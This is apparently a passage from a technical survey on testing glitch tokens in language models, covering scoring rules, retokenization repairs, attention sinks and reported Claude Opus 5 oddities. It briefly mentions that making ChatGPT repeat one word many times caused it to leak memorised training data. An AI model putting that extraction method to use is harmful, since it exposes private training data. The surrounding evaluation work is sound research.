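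Rumbelow and Watkins found a similar division in 2023 between "truly weird" and "merely confused" tokens. When they prompted GPT-3 and GPT-J many times with every token, they again saw separate problems with "headless" fragments, such as "ertain", "acebook" and "ortunately", and with "true glitch tokens", such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd". A fragment like "ertain" almost always follows a "c" in ordinary text, so a model has rarely had to write it at the start of a word.

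*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* sorted failures into five types, including "spelling mistakes" such as "werden" for "wurden" and "hallucinatory completion" such as "justice" for " davidjl". Spelling mistakes made up 27% of the failed copies for Llama 2 7B Chat but 2% for GPT-4. "Random characters" was the largest group for every model, at 72% for GPT-4. This label is misleading because the study applied it to tokens made only of punctuation, whatever the error looked like. For example, GPT-4 copied `]!=` as `]=!=`, and the study counted this as random even though the copy only added one character. The 72% therefore mainly shows that GPT-4 had trouble with strings of punctuation.

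A tester can measure how close a copy is with the *edit distance* $d$, the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the copy into the token. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$s = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(\text{length of token},\ \text{length of copy})}.$$

The answers in this table all come from real tests. The calculation ignores leading spaces.

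| Token | Model's answer | Edits | Similarity | Code to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wurden | werden | 1 | 0.83 | other form of the word |
| romatic | romantic | 1 | 0.88 | similar spelling |
| `]!=` | `]=!=` | 1 | 0.75 | similar spelling |
| ignty | sovereignty | 6 | 0.45 | completed fragment |
| davidjl | justice | 7 | 0.00 | unrelated |

Similarity alone would put "sovereignty" closer to the unrelated answers than to the near misses, although it contains the whole token. The program should also check whether the answer contains the token as part of a longer word. A person should look at the results as well. For example, "romatic" is more likely a fragment of "aromatic" or "chromatic" than a misspelling of "romantic", so the model changed the word instead of completing it.

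Similarity scores can mislead for short Chinese phrases. 天天中彩票 and 天天好彩票 differ in one character out of five, which gives a similarity of 0.8, but they are different slogans and separate tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. A model that returns one for the other has confused two tokens rather than misspelled one. A lookup in the vocabulary will find such cases. Similarity also misses answers with the right meaning in the wrong form, like GPT-5's Malayalam word for an Abkhaz token, so these need a separate code too.

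### Scoring by probability

If the tester can see the model's next-token probabilities, there is no need to mark any text. For each of their three prompts, Land and Bartolo let the model generate three tokens and note the probability of the tested token at each position. They then take the highest of the nine values:

$$m(t) = \max_{k=1,2,3}\ \max_{j=1,2,3}\ P(t \mid \text{prompt } k \text{ and the first } j-1 \text{ generated tokens}).$$

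They count the token as confirmed, meaning that the model fails to repeat it, if $m(t)$ is below 1%. Because $m(t)$ is the maximum over nine positions, the model has nine chances to produce the token. It may, for instance, start with a quotation mark and reach the token only at the second position. If the token stays below 1% at all nine positions, the model hardly ever writes it, even when the prompt asks for an exact copy.

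A token can pass under this rule and fail a text comparison, or the reverse. Testers usually use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. The probabilities below are invented, and each row shows the position where the tested token has its highest probability.

| Case | Tested token | Strongest rival | Text comparison | 1% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal copy | 0.97 | 0.01 | pass | not confirmed |
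| Near miss | 0.30 | 0.60, a similar word | fail | not confirmed |
| Copy in smaller tokens | 0.004 | 0.95, the first part of the same text | pass | confirmed |
| Unrelated answer | 0.0001 | 0.70, another word | fail | confirmed |

The near miss fails the text comparison because the similar word is more probable, but the correct token's probability of 0.30 is far above the 1% threshold. The two tests probably disagree often in this way, because a correct token with a probability between 1% and about 50% can be less probable than another token. In the third row, the model can spell the text and writes it in pieces. The copy is perfect, but the model gives the single token almost no probability. Land and Bartolo's rule detects this low probability, which is useful in a search for under-trained tokens but doesn't mean that the model can't repeat the text.

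Land and Bartolo acknowledge that their rule misses some tokens that cause wrong answers in ordinary use, mainly because the threshold is strict and the prompts are repetitive. About 20 correct copies in the prompt may be enough for a model to continue the pattern with a token it would get wrong after a single mention.

Some providers of closed models show only the most probable tokens. The rule can still work if they list enough of them. A token outside the list can't be more probable than the least probable token on it, and its probability can't exceed what the listed tokens leave over. If the listed tokens add up to 99.5%, any missing token has a probability of at most 0.5%, which is below the threshold at that position.

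### Why the counts for Llama 2 7B differ so much

Researchers have used both methods on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model with 32,000 tokens. GlitchProber's repetition test flagged 6,425 of them (20%), while Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 tokens. The GlitchHunter study reports that its search found an average of 1,494 glitch tokens in this model, or 65% of the total, which implies a total of about 2,300.

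| | GlitchProber | GlitchHunter study | Land and Bartolo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | chat | chat | apparently base |
| Tokens tested | all 32,000 | all 32,000 | the 639 most suspicious |
| Prompt | bare request | worked examples and a begun answer | three repetitive prompts |
| A token counts if | the copy isn't exact | it fails copying, spelling or counting | its probability stays below 1% |
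| Tokens found | 6,425 | about 2,300 | 20 |

Land and Bartolo don't state whether they used the base or chat version of this model, but they add "Chat" to another model's name and not to this one's, and they designed their prompts for base models. The version may matter because a chat model tends to add remarks around its answer, and an exact-match rule can count such answers as errors.

The number of tokens tested has only a limited effect on the number confirmed. Land and Bartolo tested the 639 most suspicious tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, and only 20 failed and were confirmed. When they tested all of OLMo's eligible tokens, the number confirmed rose 9%, from 175 to 191. A similar increase would bring Llama 2's total to about 22.

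Most of the gap must therefore come from the prompts, the scoring, and the model version. GlitchHunter and GlitchProber tested the same chat version, so their results can be compared without that last factor. GlitchHunter's 2,300 tokens include those that failed only in spelling or counting, so at most 2,300 failed its repetition test. At least 4,100 of the 6,425 tokens that failed GlitchProber's test, or 64%, must therefore have passed GlitchHunter's repetition test. This difference must come from the prompts or the scoring.

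The figure of 2,300 is approximate. Other figures in the GlitchHunter study, for a random half of the vocabulary, imply a total of about 1,800, which would widen the gap.

The cause is less clear in those 4,100 or more cases. GlitchProber's prompt has no worked example, and the paper doesn't explain how it scored answers with added remarks, quotation marks or dropped spaces. GlitchProber tested every vocabulary entry, including single bytes that can't appear in a prompt as text, but Llama 2 has only 256 of these, enough to explain at most 4% of the failures. Strict marking of chatty answers seems the most likely cause, because a model that couldn't read a fifth of its vocabulary would have had trouble with ordinary conversation.

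The count of 20 tokens underestimates how often copying fails, because the 1% rule doesn't count near misses. Comparing the two rules directly would require running one set of prompts on one version of the model, saving both the text and the probabilities, and applying both rules to the same answers.

### Spelling and counting characters

Besides repetition, GlitchHunter's test asks the model to spell the token with hyphens between the letters and to give its length. Tang and colleagues use the same three tasks in GlitchQuiz. They require every character of the spelling to be correct and in order, and the length to equal the token's number of Unicode characters.

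A model can repeat a single token without knowing its letters, so spelling a token requires knowledge that copying it doesn't. Llama 2 7B Chat spelled "atform", a fragment of "platform", as F-A-R-M-T-B. In the counting test, it gave the length of "Bitmap" as 7 instead of 6, and Mistral 7B gave the length of "NSString" as 12 instead of 8.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published counts of glitch tokens in ten models under three definitions. The table shows six of the models, with percentages of the vocabulary in brackets. The last column gives the share of all failing tokens that fail only the counting test.

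| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any test | Only counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.2%) | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.4%) | 15.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 (9.0%) | 35,152 (13.4%) | 48,287 (18.4%) | 27.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 (8.3%) | 29,560 (11.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) | 18.0% |
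| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 (13.8%) | 6,240 (19.5%) | 29.5% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the broadest definition gives almost twice as many glitch tokens as repetition alone. Across the ten models, 15% to 29% of the failing tokens fail only because the model miscounted the characters.

Tang and colleagues argue that miscounting is largely a property of particular tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test and the models can therefore evidently count characters. But long strings are harder to count, so length could also explain the failures. A model that counts reliably up to eight letters and guesses beyond that would also pass on most of its vocabulary, and its failures would depend on length, not on the quality of the embeddings. Testing this would require comparing the failing tokens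 with ordinary tokens of the same length.

There are two reasons to doubt that miscounting is a token fault. First, a token that fails only the counting test has passed the spelling test, so the model can write its letters in the right order and has the information it needs to count them. Second, the model can work through the letters one at a time when it spells, whereas the counting prompt requires the total straight away.

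Differences between larger and smaller models also suggest a general weakness in counting. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B share a vocabulary, but the larger model has 14% fewer tokens that fail repetition and 56% fewer that fail only counting (2,390 instead of 5,447). The two Gemma models show the same pattern, with reductions of 7% and 51%. If miscounting came from the same defect as failed copying, the two reductions should have been more similar. The larger models may also have learned more about each token, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

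The number of characters in a string can also be ambiguous. हिंदी, the Hindi word for "Hindi", has five Unicode characters, but a reader sees two units because the vowel signs attach to the consonants. GlitchQuiz's rule would mark an answer of 2 as wrong. Nor does the prompt tell the model whether to count a leading space.

To test whether a model can read a token, a tester should base the main score on repetition, report spelling separately, and leave counting out of the definition of a glitch token. Counting can still serve as an extra test if the model has to list the characters before giving the total, as in one of Tang and colleagues' additional prompts. The tester can then see whether the model listed the wrong characters or miscounted them.

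### Greedy decoding and rewording

All these studies set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0. This amounts to greedy decoding, so the same prompt should produce the same answer each time. The GlitchHunter study still ran each test five times. Repeating a test can reveal small differences in how a server does its calculations, but not how the model would respond to a different wording.

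Suppose the model is asked to repeat "wurden" and gives it a probability of 0.51, against 0.46 for "werden", and that a slight rewording of the prompt changes these to 0.45 and 0.52. With greedy decoding, the model passes every time with the first prompt and fails every time with the second, which hides how close the two probabilities are. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would show this, because the model would write "wurden" in about half of the runs with either prompt.

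A token that passes several prompts can still fail another. In their work on repairs, Tang and colleagues accepted a replacement for a glitch token only if it passed seven differently worded checks, but about 2% of the accepted replacements for Qwen3.8-27B then failed at least one of the three GlitchQuiz tests.

As in the interpretation task, the remedy is to use several wordings, each with greedy decoding, and report how many of them each token passes. The wordings should differ more than garak's six, which vary in little besides the word "please". Tang and colleagues wrote four kinds of repetition prompt for choosing repairs. These ask the model to repeat the string directly, extract it from a sentence, return it after the prompt has assigned it to a label such as "A", or pick it from a list. Picking from a list is the easiest to mark but the weakest test of copying, because the model can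 answer correctly just by recognizing the token among the options.

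## Finding out why a token failed

A wrong copy or a wrong explanation shows that a model failed on a token, but not why. The token's embedding may be poor, the model may not know the phrase, or the model may have refused to answer. Comparing the copy and the explanation for the same token rules out some of these causes, and a few more prompts can usually distinguish between the remaining ones.

### The four combinations

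| Explains the token | Repeats the token | Causes that fit |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no fault that these tests detect, though a lenient judge or a copy in smaller tokens can hide one |
| yes | no | suppressed output, autocorrection, refusal to print the text, or a scoring rule that is too strict |
| no | yes | copying without meaning, refusal to explain, or a judge's mistake |
| no | no | poor input embedding, refusal of both requests, or an unfamiliar phrase whose token also has a suppressed output |

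If a token has a *poor input embedding*, the model can't identify which token it received, so it fails both tests. If a token has a *suppressed output*, the model identifies it but scores it too low to write it. Under-trained tokens often have both problems. In *autocorrection*, the model replaces the token with a more common string, such as "romantic" for "romatic".

A model can also copy a phrase without understanding it, because it seems to have separate mechanisms for copying tokens and copying meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied *induction heads*, parts of a model's attention layers that find individual tokens earlier in the text and make the model more likely to write them again. It also identified a second kind of head, which copies whole words by meaning and takes part in translation. Models needed the token-level heads to copy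 nonsense. With these heads disabled, they paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

This may also explain some near misses. If the token-level mechanism fails on a token but the model still represents its meaning, the model might write a related word, as GPT-5 apparently did when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". That is a guess, since one example can't show which mechanism produced the answer.

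Refusals can cause a failure in either test, and they may not be visible in the answer. The blog post *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes 720 API calls to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In 10.7% of them, the API reported a refusal as the reason the answer stopped. All 12 attempts with the harmless title "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" ended in a refusal with no visible text. A scoring program that reads only the text would record these as 12 failed answers, so testers should save the stop reason too.

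### Repetition also tests reading

Zhang and colleagues treat repetition as a measure of generation, but a model can't copy a token that it hasn't identified. Let $r$ be the share of tokens that a model identifies, $w$ the share of those that it can write, and $k$ the share of those that it can explain. Ignoring lucky guesses, refusals and marking errors,

$$\text{repetition score} = r\,w, \qquad \text{interpretation score} = r\,k.$$

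A model that identifies 60% of the tokens and can write 90% of those scores 54% on repetition, the same as a model that identifies 90% and can write 60% of those. The first model's main problem is reading, and the second's is writing. The interpretation score can't separate these cases because it adds another unknown, $k$. A low repetition score is therefore evidence of a problem somewhere between reading and writing, but not specifically in writing.

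### Why separate accuracies aren't enough

Zhang and colleagues report one accuracy for each task. GPT-4o explained 43.7% of the polluted tokens and repeated 54.2%, so it failed to explain 56.3% and failed to repeat 45.8%. If both tests used the same tokens, the share $B$ that failed both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ 56.3 + 45.8 - 100) \le B \le \min(56.3,\ 45.8),$$

which gives a range from 2.1% to 45.8%. For 773 tokens, that is anywhere from about 16 to 354. The table shows the two extremes, along with the result if success on one task were unrelated to success on the other.

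| Combination | Least overlap between failures | Unrelated | Most overlap between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains and repeats | 0% | 23.7% | 43.7% |
| Explains only | 43.7% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Repeats only | 54.2% | 30.5% | 10.5% |
| Neither | 2.1% | 25.8% | 45.8% |

These columns would lead to very different diagnoses. If the failures on the two tests overlapped as little as possible, GPT-4o passed at least one test on 97.9% of the tokens, so it must have identified nearly all of them. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, it might have been unable to read almost half. Zhang and colleagues' nine models with the polluted vocabulary lost about as much on one task as on the other, which may suggest that the same tokens failed both, but different tokens could also have produced similar losses.

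GPT-4-turbo is an exception because it repeated every polluted phrase. It scored 72.2% on interpretation, so it repeated the other 27.8% without an explanation that the judge accepted. GPT-4-turbo processes these phrases as smaller tokens, so copying without a correct explanation is common even when a model doesn't process the phrases as polluted tokens.

A study generally has to report its results token by token. Each row should contain the token ID, both answers, both marks and any refusal. Readers can then count the four combinations of marks themselves and see which tokens need further checks.

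### Follow-up checks

The checks below start with the one that changes the least. A tester can stop once only one plausible cause is left.

With an open-weight model, the tester can **retokenize the same text** by replacing the token's ID with the IDs of smaller tokens that spell it. The new IDs must decode to the same bytes, and the model should pass the repetition task on each piece separately. If the model now repeats the text correctly, it can handle the string, so the problem was with the original token. This doesn't show whether the model had failed to read that token or to write it, because the model may copy the smaller tokens one by one and so avoid both the input and output embeddings of the original.

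Users of a closed model can't usually supply token IDs, but they can often make the tokenizer split a string differently by inserting a space in the middle. If the tokenizer is public, the tester can use it to check the new split. Because the space also changes the text, the tester should make the same change to some control tokens.

A leading space can matter just as much. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reports that GPT-4 repeated " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The token, number 23282, includes the leading space. If a program strips that space from the prompt, it removes the token under test, and the model may appear to have recovered.

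**The tester can describe the token and ask the model to write it.** For 北京赛车, the tester could ask for the Chinese name of a Beijing lottery game with a car-racing theme. The prompt doesn't contain the token, so the token's input embedding can't cause a failure. A correct answer shows that the model knows the phrase and can write it in some form. To find out whether the model wrote the single token, the tester needs the generated token IDs, because running the answer through the tokenizer would produce the single token even if the model had written several smaller ones. A wrong answer may only mean that the model doesn't know the phrase or that the description was too vague.

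**Multiple choice.** The tester gives the model a description and four tokens labelled A to D, and asks for the letter of the token that fits the description. The model has to read the token but not write it. All four options should be suspect tokens on similar topics. If the other three were ordinary words, the model could find the right answer by elimination. The tester should also ask the question four times, putting the right answer in a different position each time. A model that always answers "B" then gets one out of four, and a model that guesses at random gets all four with a probability of $(1/4)^4$, or 0.4%.

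The last check is to **test a model with another tokenizer**, one that splits the phrase into ordinary small tokens. If that model can't explain the phrase either, the phrase may simply be obscure. This check comes last because the other model also has different training data and abilities. Using two or three such models makes it less likely that one model's gap in knowledge decides the result.

The table shows what to expect if a token has only one of three common problems.

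| Check | Poor input embedding | Suppressed output | Unfamiliar phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retokenize or insert a space | explains and repeats | explains and repeats | repeats but doesn't explain |
| Token from a description | may succeed | writes it in smaller tokens, or fails | fails |
| Pick from a list | near chance | succeeds | near chance |
| Another tokenizer | explains and repeats | explains and repeats | repeats, but often doesn't explain |

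Having the model pick from a list is the best way to distinguish a poor input embedding from a suppressed output, because retokenizing can fix both. Retokenizing may not help with autocorrection, since a model may turn "romatic" into "romantic" even when it reads the word in pieces. Land and Bartolo's password prompt is a more useful check for autocorrection.

### Retokenizing the failing tokens of ten models

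GlitchPatch, an October 2026 preprint by Tang and colleagues, applies the retokenization check to whole vocabularies. Its opening example is "fortawesome", which a model misunderstood until a space split it into ordinary tokens. Because the change to the text could itself have helped, Tang and colleagues also kept the text unchanged and replaced only the token's ID. The model then correctly described an icon library, so it evidently contained the information but couldn't retrieve it from the single token.

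They first deleted the final merge that creates each failing token in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B, so that the tokenizer would output the token's parts instead. This repaired 36.8% of the failing tokens in Llama and 40.7% in Qwen, meaning that those tokens now passed all three tests of repetition, spelling and counting characters.

The change also damaged 9.7% of Llama's normal tokens and 6.5% of Qwen's, and the total number of failures rose. For example, Qwen fails on the token "rastructure", but the tokenizer also needs that token to build "Infrastructure". With the merge gone, the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and Qwen failed on that word as well. A split can therefore be worse than the original token, and a failure after retokenizing doesn't prove that the string is the problem.

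To avoid this damage, Tang and colleagues left the tokenizer unchanged and replaced only the IDs of failing tokens in the prompt. They compared several fixed rules with a search for the best split of each token. The table shows the percentage of failing tokens that each method repaired.

| How the model received the text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split at the last merge | 38.4 | 41.9 | 43.5 |
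| Split two merges deep | 35.1 | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| Split three merges deep | 39.2 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| Single characters or bytes | 47.6 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| Best split found for each token | 85.0 | 87.5 | 89.0 |

Across all ten models, the best split repaired an average of 85.1% of the failing tokens, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0%. The average was 82.2% for the tokens that had failed repetition, so the result doesn't depend on counting errors.

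The search works as follows:

1. List the ways to build the text from tokens that passed all three tests.
2. Rank these splits by how often their pieces, and neighbouring pairs of pieces, fail some extra prompts. Keep the best eight, none of which may add more than eight tokens.
3. Discard any split that fails one of three check prompts, and score the rest on 12 others, four for each skill.
4. Accept the split with the highest score if the score exceeds 0.05 and the split also passes four further prompts.

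The score in step 3 is

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8},$$

where $m_+$ is the number of prompts that the original token passed, $N_{\text{fix}}$ the number that it failed and the split passes, $N_{\text{reg}}$ the number that it passed and the split fails, and $\Delta$ the number of added tokens. Suppose the original token passes four of the 12 prompts. A split that passes all 12 and adds two tokens scores 8/12 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.66. A split of the same length that gains six prompts but loses two of the original four scores 6/12 − 2 × 2/4 − 0.005 = −0.505. The search rejects it even though it passes eight prompts instead of four.

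### What the repairs show about the token

The text and the model's weights stay the same throughout this comparison, so if the model passes with a different split, it can handle the string and the original token was the obstacle. The fixed splits show this for roughly two fifths of the failing tokens without any search, and the best splits show it for most of the others. The remaining failures are harder to interpret. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the failing tokens had no alternative split, mostly because they were single bytes or other short units.

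A repaired copy still doesn't show whether the input or the output embedding was at fault. Another measurement by Tang and colleagues points to the input side. For each model, they took 1,000 random failing tokens and had GPT-5.6-Terra write a passage around each one. They then measured how well the model predicted the 32 tokens that followed the failing one:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{32} \ln p(x_t \mid \text{everything before } x_t).$$

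Retokenizing lowered $L$ by 3.8% on average. These 32 tokens are identical in both conditions, and the model never has to write the failing token, so a suppressed output can't explain the improvement. The change is small partly because the rest of the passage already helps the model predict what follows. Because 3.8% is an average, it doesn't show that every token had a poor input embedding.

Retokenizing the prompt doesn't help when a model has to produce a bad token that isn't in its input. Tang and colleagues list these output-side failures among the cases their method doesn't fix.

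### How much the search weakens the result

Tang and colleagues selected each split using prompts about repetition, spelling and counting, then measured success with differently worded prompts about the same skills. Because each split was chosen to do well on that kind of test, 85.1% estimates how often a good split exists rather than how often an ordinary split would work.

Trying several splits also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If each of eight splits had an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one would pass for $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%, of the tokens. But a split that passed by luck would often fail on new wordings, and about 98% of the accepted splits for Qwen3.8-27B passed the final tests.

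When Tang and colleagues evaluated only the top-ranked split for each of Qwen's failing tokens, their search still repaired 71.8%, compared with 87.5% when they evaluated eight splits. The ranking used test results for the pieces, so even the single attempt involved selection. But the result suggests that much of the gain over the fixed rules comes from using pieces that the model handles well. Splitting at the last merge can produce a piece that is itself a failing token.

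None of the selection prompts includes a question about what a token means. Tang and colleagues report smaller gains on practical tasks, which are a more independent test. They don't report a control in which the prompt changes slightly but the token stays whole. Some failing tokens may be so close to passing that almost any change to the prompt would make them pass, and this control would show how many.

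When diagnosing a failure, the tester can avoid most of these problems by choosing two or three splits before seeing any answers and reporting the result for each. If the tester finds a split that works only by searching for one, they should confirm it with a new task, such as translation.

### Ordinary words repeated many times

Some failures look like token faults but depend on the length of the prompt. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that making ChatGPT repeat one ordinary word many times could cause it to drift into unrelated text and reveal memorised training data. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this kind of failure to *attention sinks* in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*.

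Attention lets a model combine information from the current token and the ones before it, in proportions that add up to 1. In many models, the later layers give the first token a very large share, even if it is unimportant. This token is the attention sink. It gives surplus attention somewhere to go while adding little to the result. In Llama 2 7B, Yona and colleagues found that the sink forms in three steps:

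1. The first attention layer mostly attends to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which gives its vector a recognisable mark.
2. A pair of neurons in an early layer responds to the mark by adding very large values to the vector.
3. Later layers give this unusually large vector much of their attention.

A long run of one word can produce the same mark. If attention gives token $j$ the proportion $a_j$, and $v_j$ is the information taken from that token, then the result is

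$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1.$$

When every token is the same word, every $v_j$ equals the same $v$, so $o = v$ whatever the proportions are. A single word attending only to itself gives the same result. The model can't use position to tell the two cases apart, because position affects $a_j$ but not $v_j$.

A real prompt has other tokens before the repeated one, but their influence shrinks as the number of copies grows. With ten other tokens, 1,000 copies and evenly spread attention, the other tokens account for only 10/1,010, or about 1%, of the result. The model then treats the repeated tokens like first tokens and gives them far too much attention, and its output goes wrong.

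Yona and colleagues confirmed the neurons' role by switching them off, which removed most of the abnormal values from both the first token and the repeated words. They also made a patch that keeps one such neuron at its normal value everywhere except at the first token. With the patch, the model kept repeating the word in the examples they show, and scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two points in each of three models.

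Creating a sink took about 450 copies in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers may not apply to current ones. The explanation is also incomplete. In Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sink, and Yona and colleagues found the exact first-layer behaviour only in that model.

A tester can recognise this failure by asking the model for a single copy of the token. If the model succeeds, the token's embeddings are probably fine. Repeating another ordinary word equally often should then cause a similar breakdown, although not every word will. One of Land and Bartolo's prompts contains only about 20 copies, far fewer than the numbers above. But Yona and colleagues saw Pythia 12B start describing 3D printing after only 50 copies of "as", so repetitive prompts need the same check with ordinary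 words.

### The "see the below" reports about Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues cite a post about Claude Opus 5, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. In the post, the user sends only the words "see the below" and a dividing line. Opus 5 sometimes replies with what looks like another user's message, such as a text-message transcript or a request for advice. Hruss first suspected that these were other people's prompts, but now thinks the model is continuing what looks like an unfinished message, as a base model would.

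Two observations in the post support this explanation. When Hruss asked Opus 5 why it had written the text, its answers consistently attributed the text to the user. Changing the request to "see the math proof below" made it write a proof, so it had read the words correctly. But the effect is hard to reproduce. One commenter saw it in about 70% of attempts, while another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the API.

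The blog Austin's Nerdy Things tested a related trigger in July 2026 with about 1,370 API calls. Claude ran the experiments, and nobody has peer-reviewed them. The first tests used short pieces of punctuation with no other text. In Markdown, a simple formatting language, "##" begins a heading and "---" draws a dividing line. Answers averaged 1,849 tokens for "##" and 1,326 for "---". For "--", which does neither, Opus 5 correctly replied that the message looked empty, in 96 tokens on average. The web code for a dividing line, `<hr>`, didn't trigger long documents either. These averages come from only 72 calls across more than a dozen inputs, and lengths varied widely even for identical prompts.

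The clearest sign that Opus 5 was continuing the user's text came from a message that ended with "layout: post" in the header of an unfinished document. Some answers began with "_id" or "_title", which turned the last word into "post_id" or "post_title". Opus 5 could hardly have done this without reading that word. By contrast, when the message was the plain phrase "The quick brown fo", Opus 5 pointed out in all 12 attempts that the text had been cut off.

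A *system prompt*, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message, also made a large difference. Without one, Austin's Nerdy Things got a long document from "---" in seven to ten of 12 calls, depending on the settings. It got none in 24 calls with a system prompt stating that Claude was chatting with a user, but still got nine in 12 calls with the shorter "You are a helpful assistant."

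An unfinished message explains these results much better than a faulty token does. Several different strings trigger the behaviour, the answers often build on the text correctly, and describing the conversation stops it without changing the string. The difference between "---" and "--" could come from their tokens, but nobody seems to have tested this by retokenizing the prompt. Until someone identifies a token that Opus 5 fails to explain or repeat, the case doesn't show that it has a glitch token.

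The same behaviour could produce false failures in a token test, especially if the token is a piece of Markdown and the prompt is very short. Testers who use an API should include a system prompt that describes a conversation with a user, and run the same prompt on ordinary tokens.

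## What the results show about internal understanding

Zhang and colleagues describe the interpretation task as a measure of "internal comprehension" and the repetition task as a measure of "external generation capability". For comprehension, they cite *CUTE* by Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024), a benchmark of what models know about their own tokens. But CUTE mainly tests whether a model knows a token's spelling, so it can't show that asking for an explanation measures comprehension. That claim, and the matching one about copying, seem to rest on three premises:

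1. If a model explains a token correctly, it has stored the token's meaning.
2. If it explains the token wrongly, it hasn't stored the meaning.
3. If it copies the token correctly, it has recognised the token.

Each premise draws a conclusion about a lasting ability from one answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against this, using a distinction from cognitive science between *competence*, the underlying ability, and *performance*, how the ability shows on one occasion. A single pass or failure doesn't establish whether a model has the ability. The paper lists tokenization among the factors that can affect a model's performance.

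According to *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), psycholinguists treat comprehension and production as related but separate abilities, and a study of more than 100,000 children found that comprehension usually comes first. The tasks don't separate these abilities as neatly as the two labels suggest. The repetition task can't measure production alone, because a model also has to read a token to copy it.

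### Working out a meaning that the model hasn't stored

When a phrase's meaning is clear from its characters, a model could explain it correctly from the spelling alone. A person who has never seen 在线观看 can still explain it, because the characters mean "online" and "watch". A model receives a token ID instead of characters, but it can do the same if it has learned the token's spelling. Most current models have learned the spelling of most of their tokens. In Tang and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen3.8-27B passed both the repetition and the spelling task on 90.5% of its vocabulary.

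To estimate how often this happens, a tester can make up phrases of the same kind, such as 月月中彩票 ("win the lottery every month"), and check that none of them is a token. If a model has stored the meanings of a share $k$ of the real tokens, and can work out a share $g$ of the rest, its score is

$$a = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

GPT-4o explained 43.7% of the polluted Chinese tokens. If it could explain a hypothetical 30% of the made-up phrases, the estimate of $k$ would be (0.437 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 20%. This is probably too low, because the made-up phrases are easier to work out when they are split into several readable tokens. The estimate also assumes that the made-up phrases are as transparent as the real ones.

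Phrases with a misleading literal meaning make a better test. A model that calls 北京赛车 (literally "Beijing racing car") a lottery game must have learned how people use the phrase.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A model may store a definition and still be unable to do much with it. We usually take a person's good explanation as a sign of wider ability. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that this shortcut is useful because asking someone to explain a principle is quicker than watching them perform over time. It isn't obvious that the shortcut also works for language models.

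Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it doesn't. They first explain that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, which a good exam can rule out. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and write incorrect haikus, so one or two questions reveal the mistake.

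To state this precisely, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function $f$ that gives each string a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. If $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation that a person might have, then a *keystone set* $S$ is a smallest set of strings for which

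$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A person who gets everything in $S$ right must have understood the concept, but a model can do the same and still be wrong elsewhere, because its interpretation may be outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake Potemkin villages.

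Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then gave the model three kinds of task on that concept.

| Task | What the model had to do | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
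| Generate | write an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the classification rate, so that a rate of 1 would mean "no better than guessing". Guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions right. They didn't double the other two rates.

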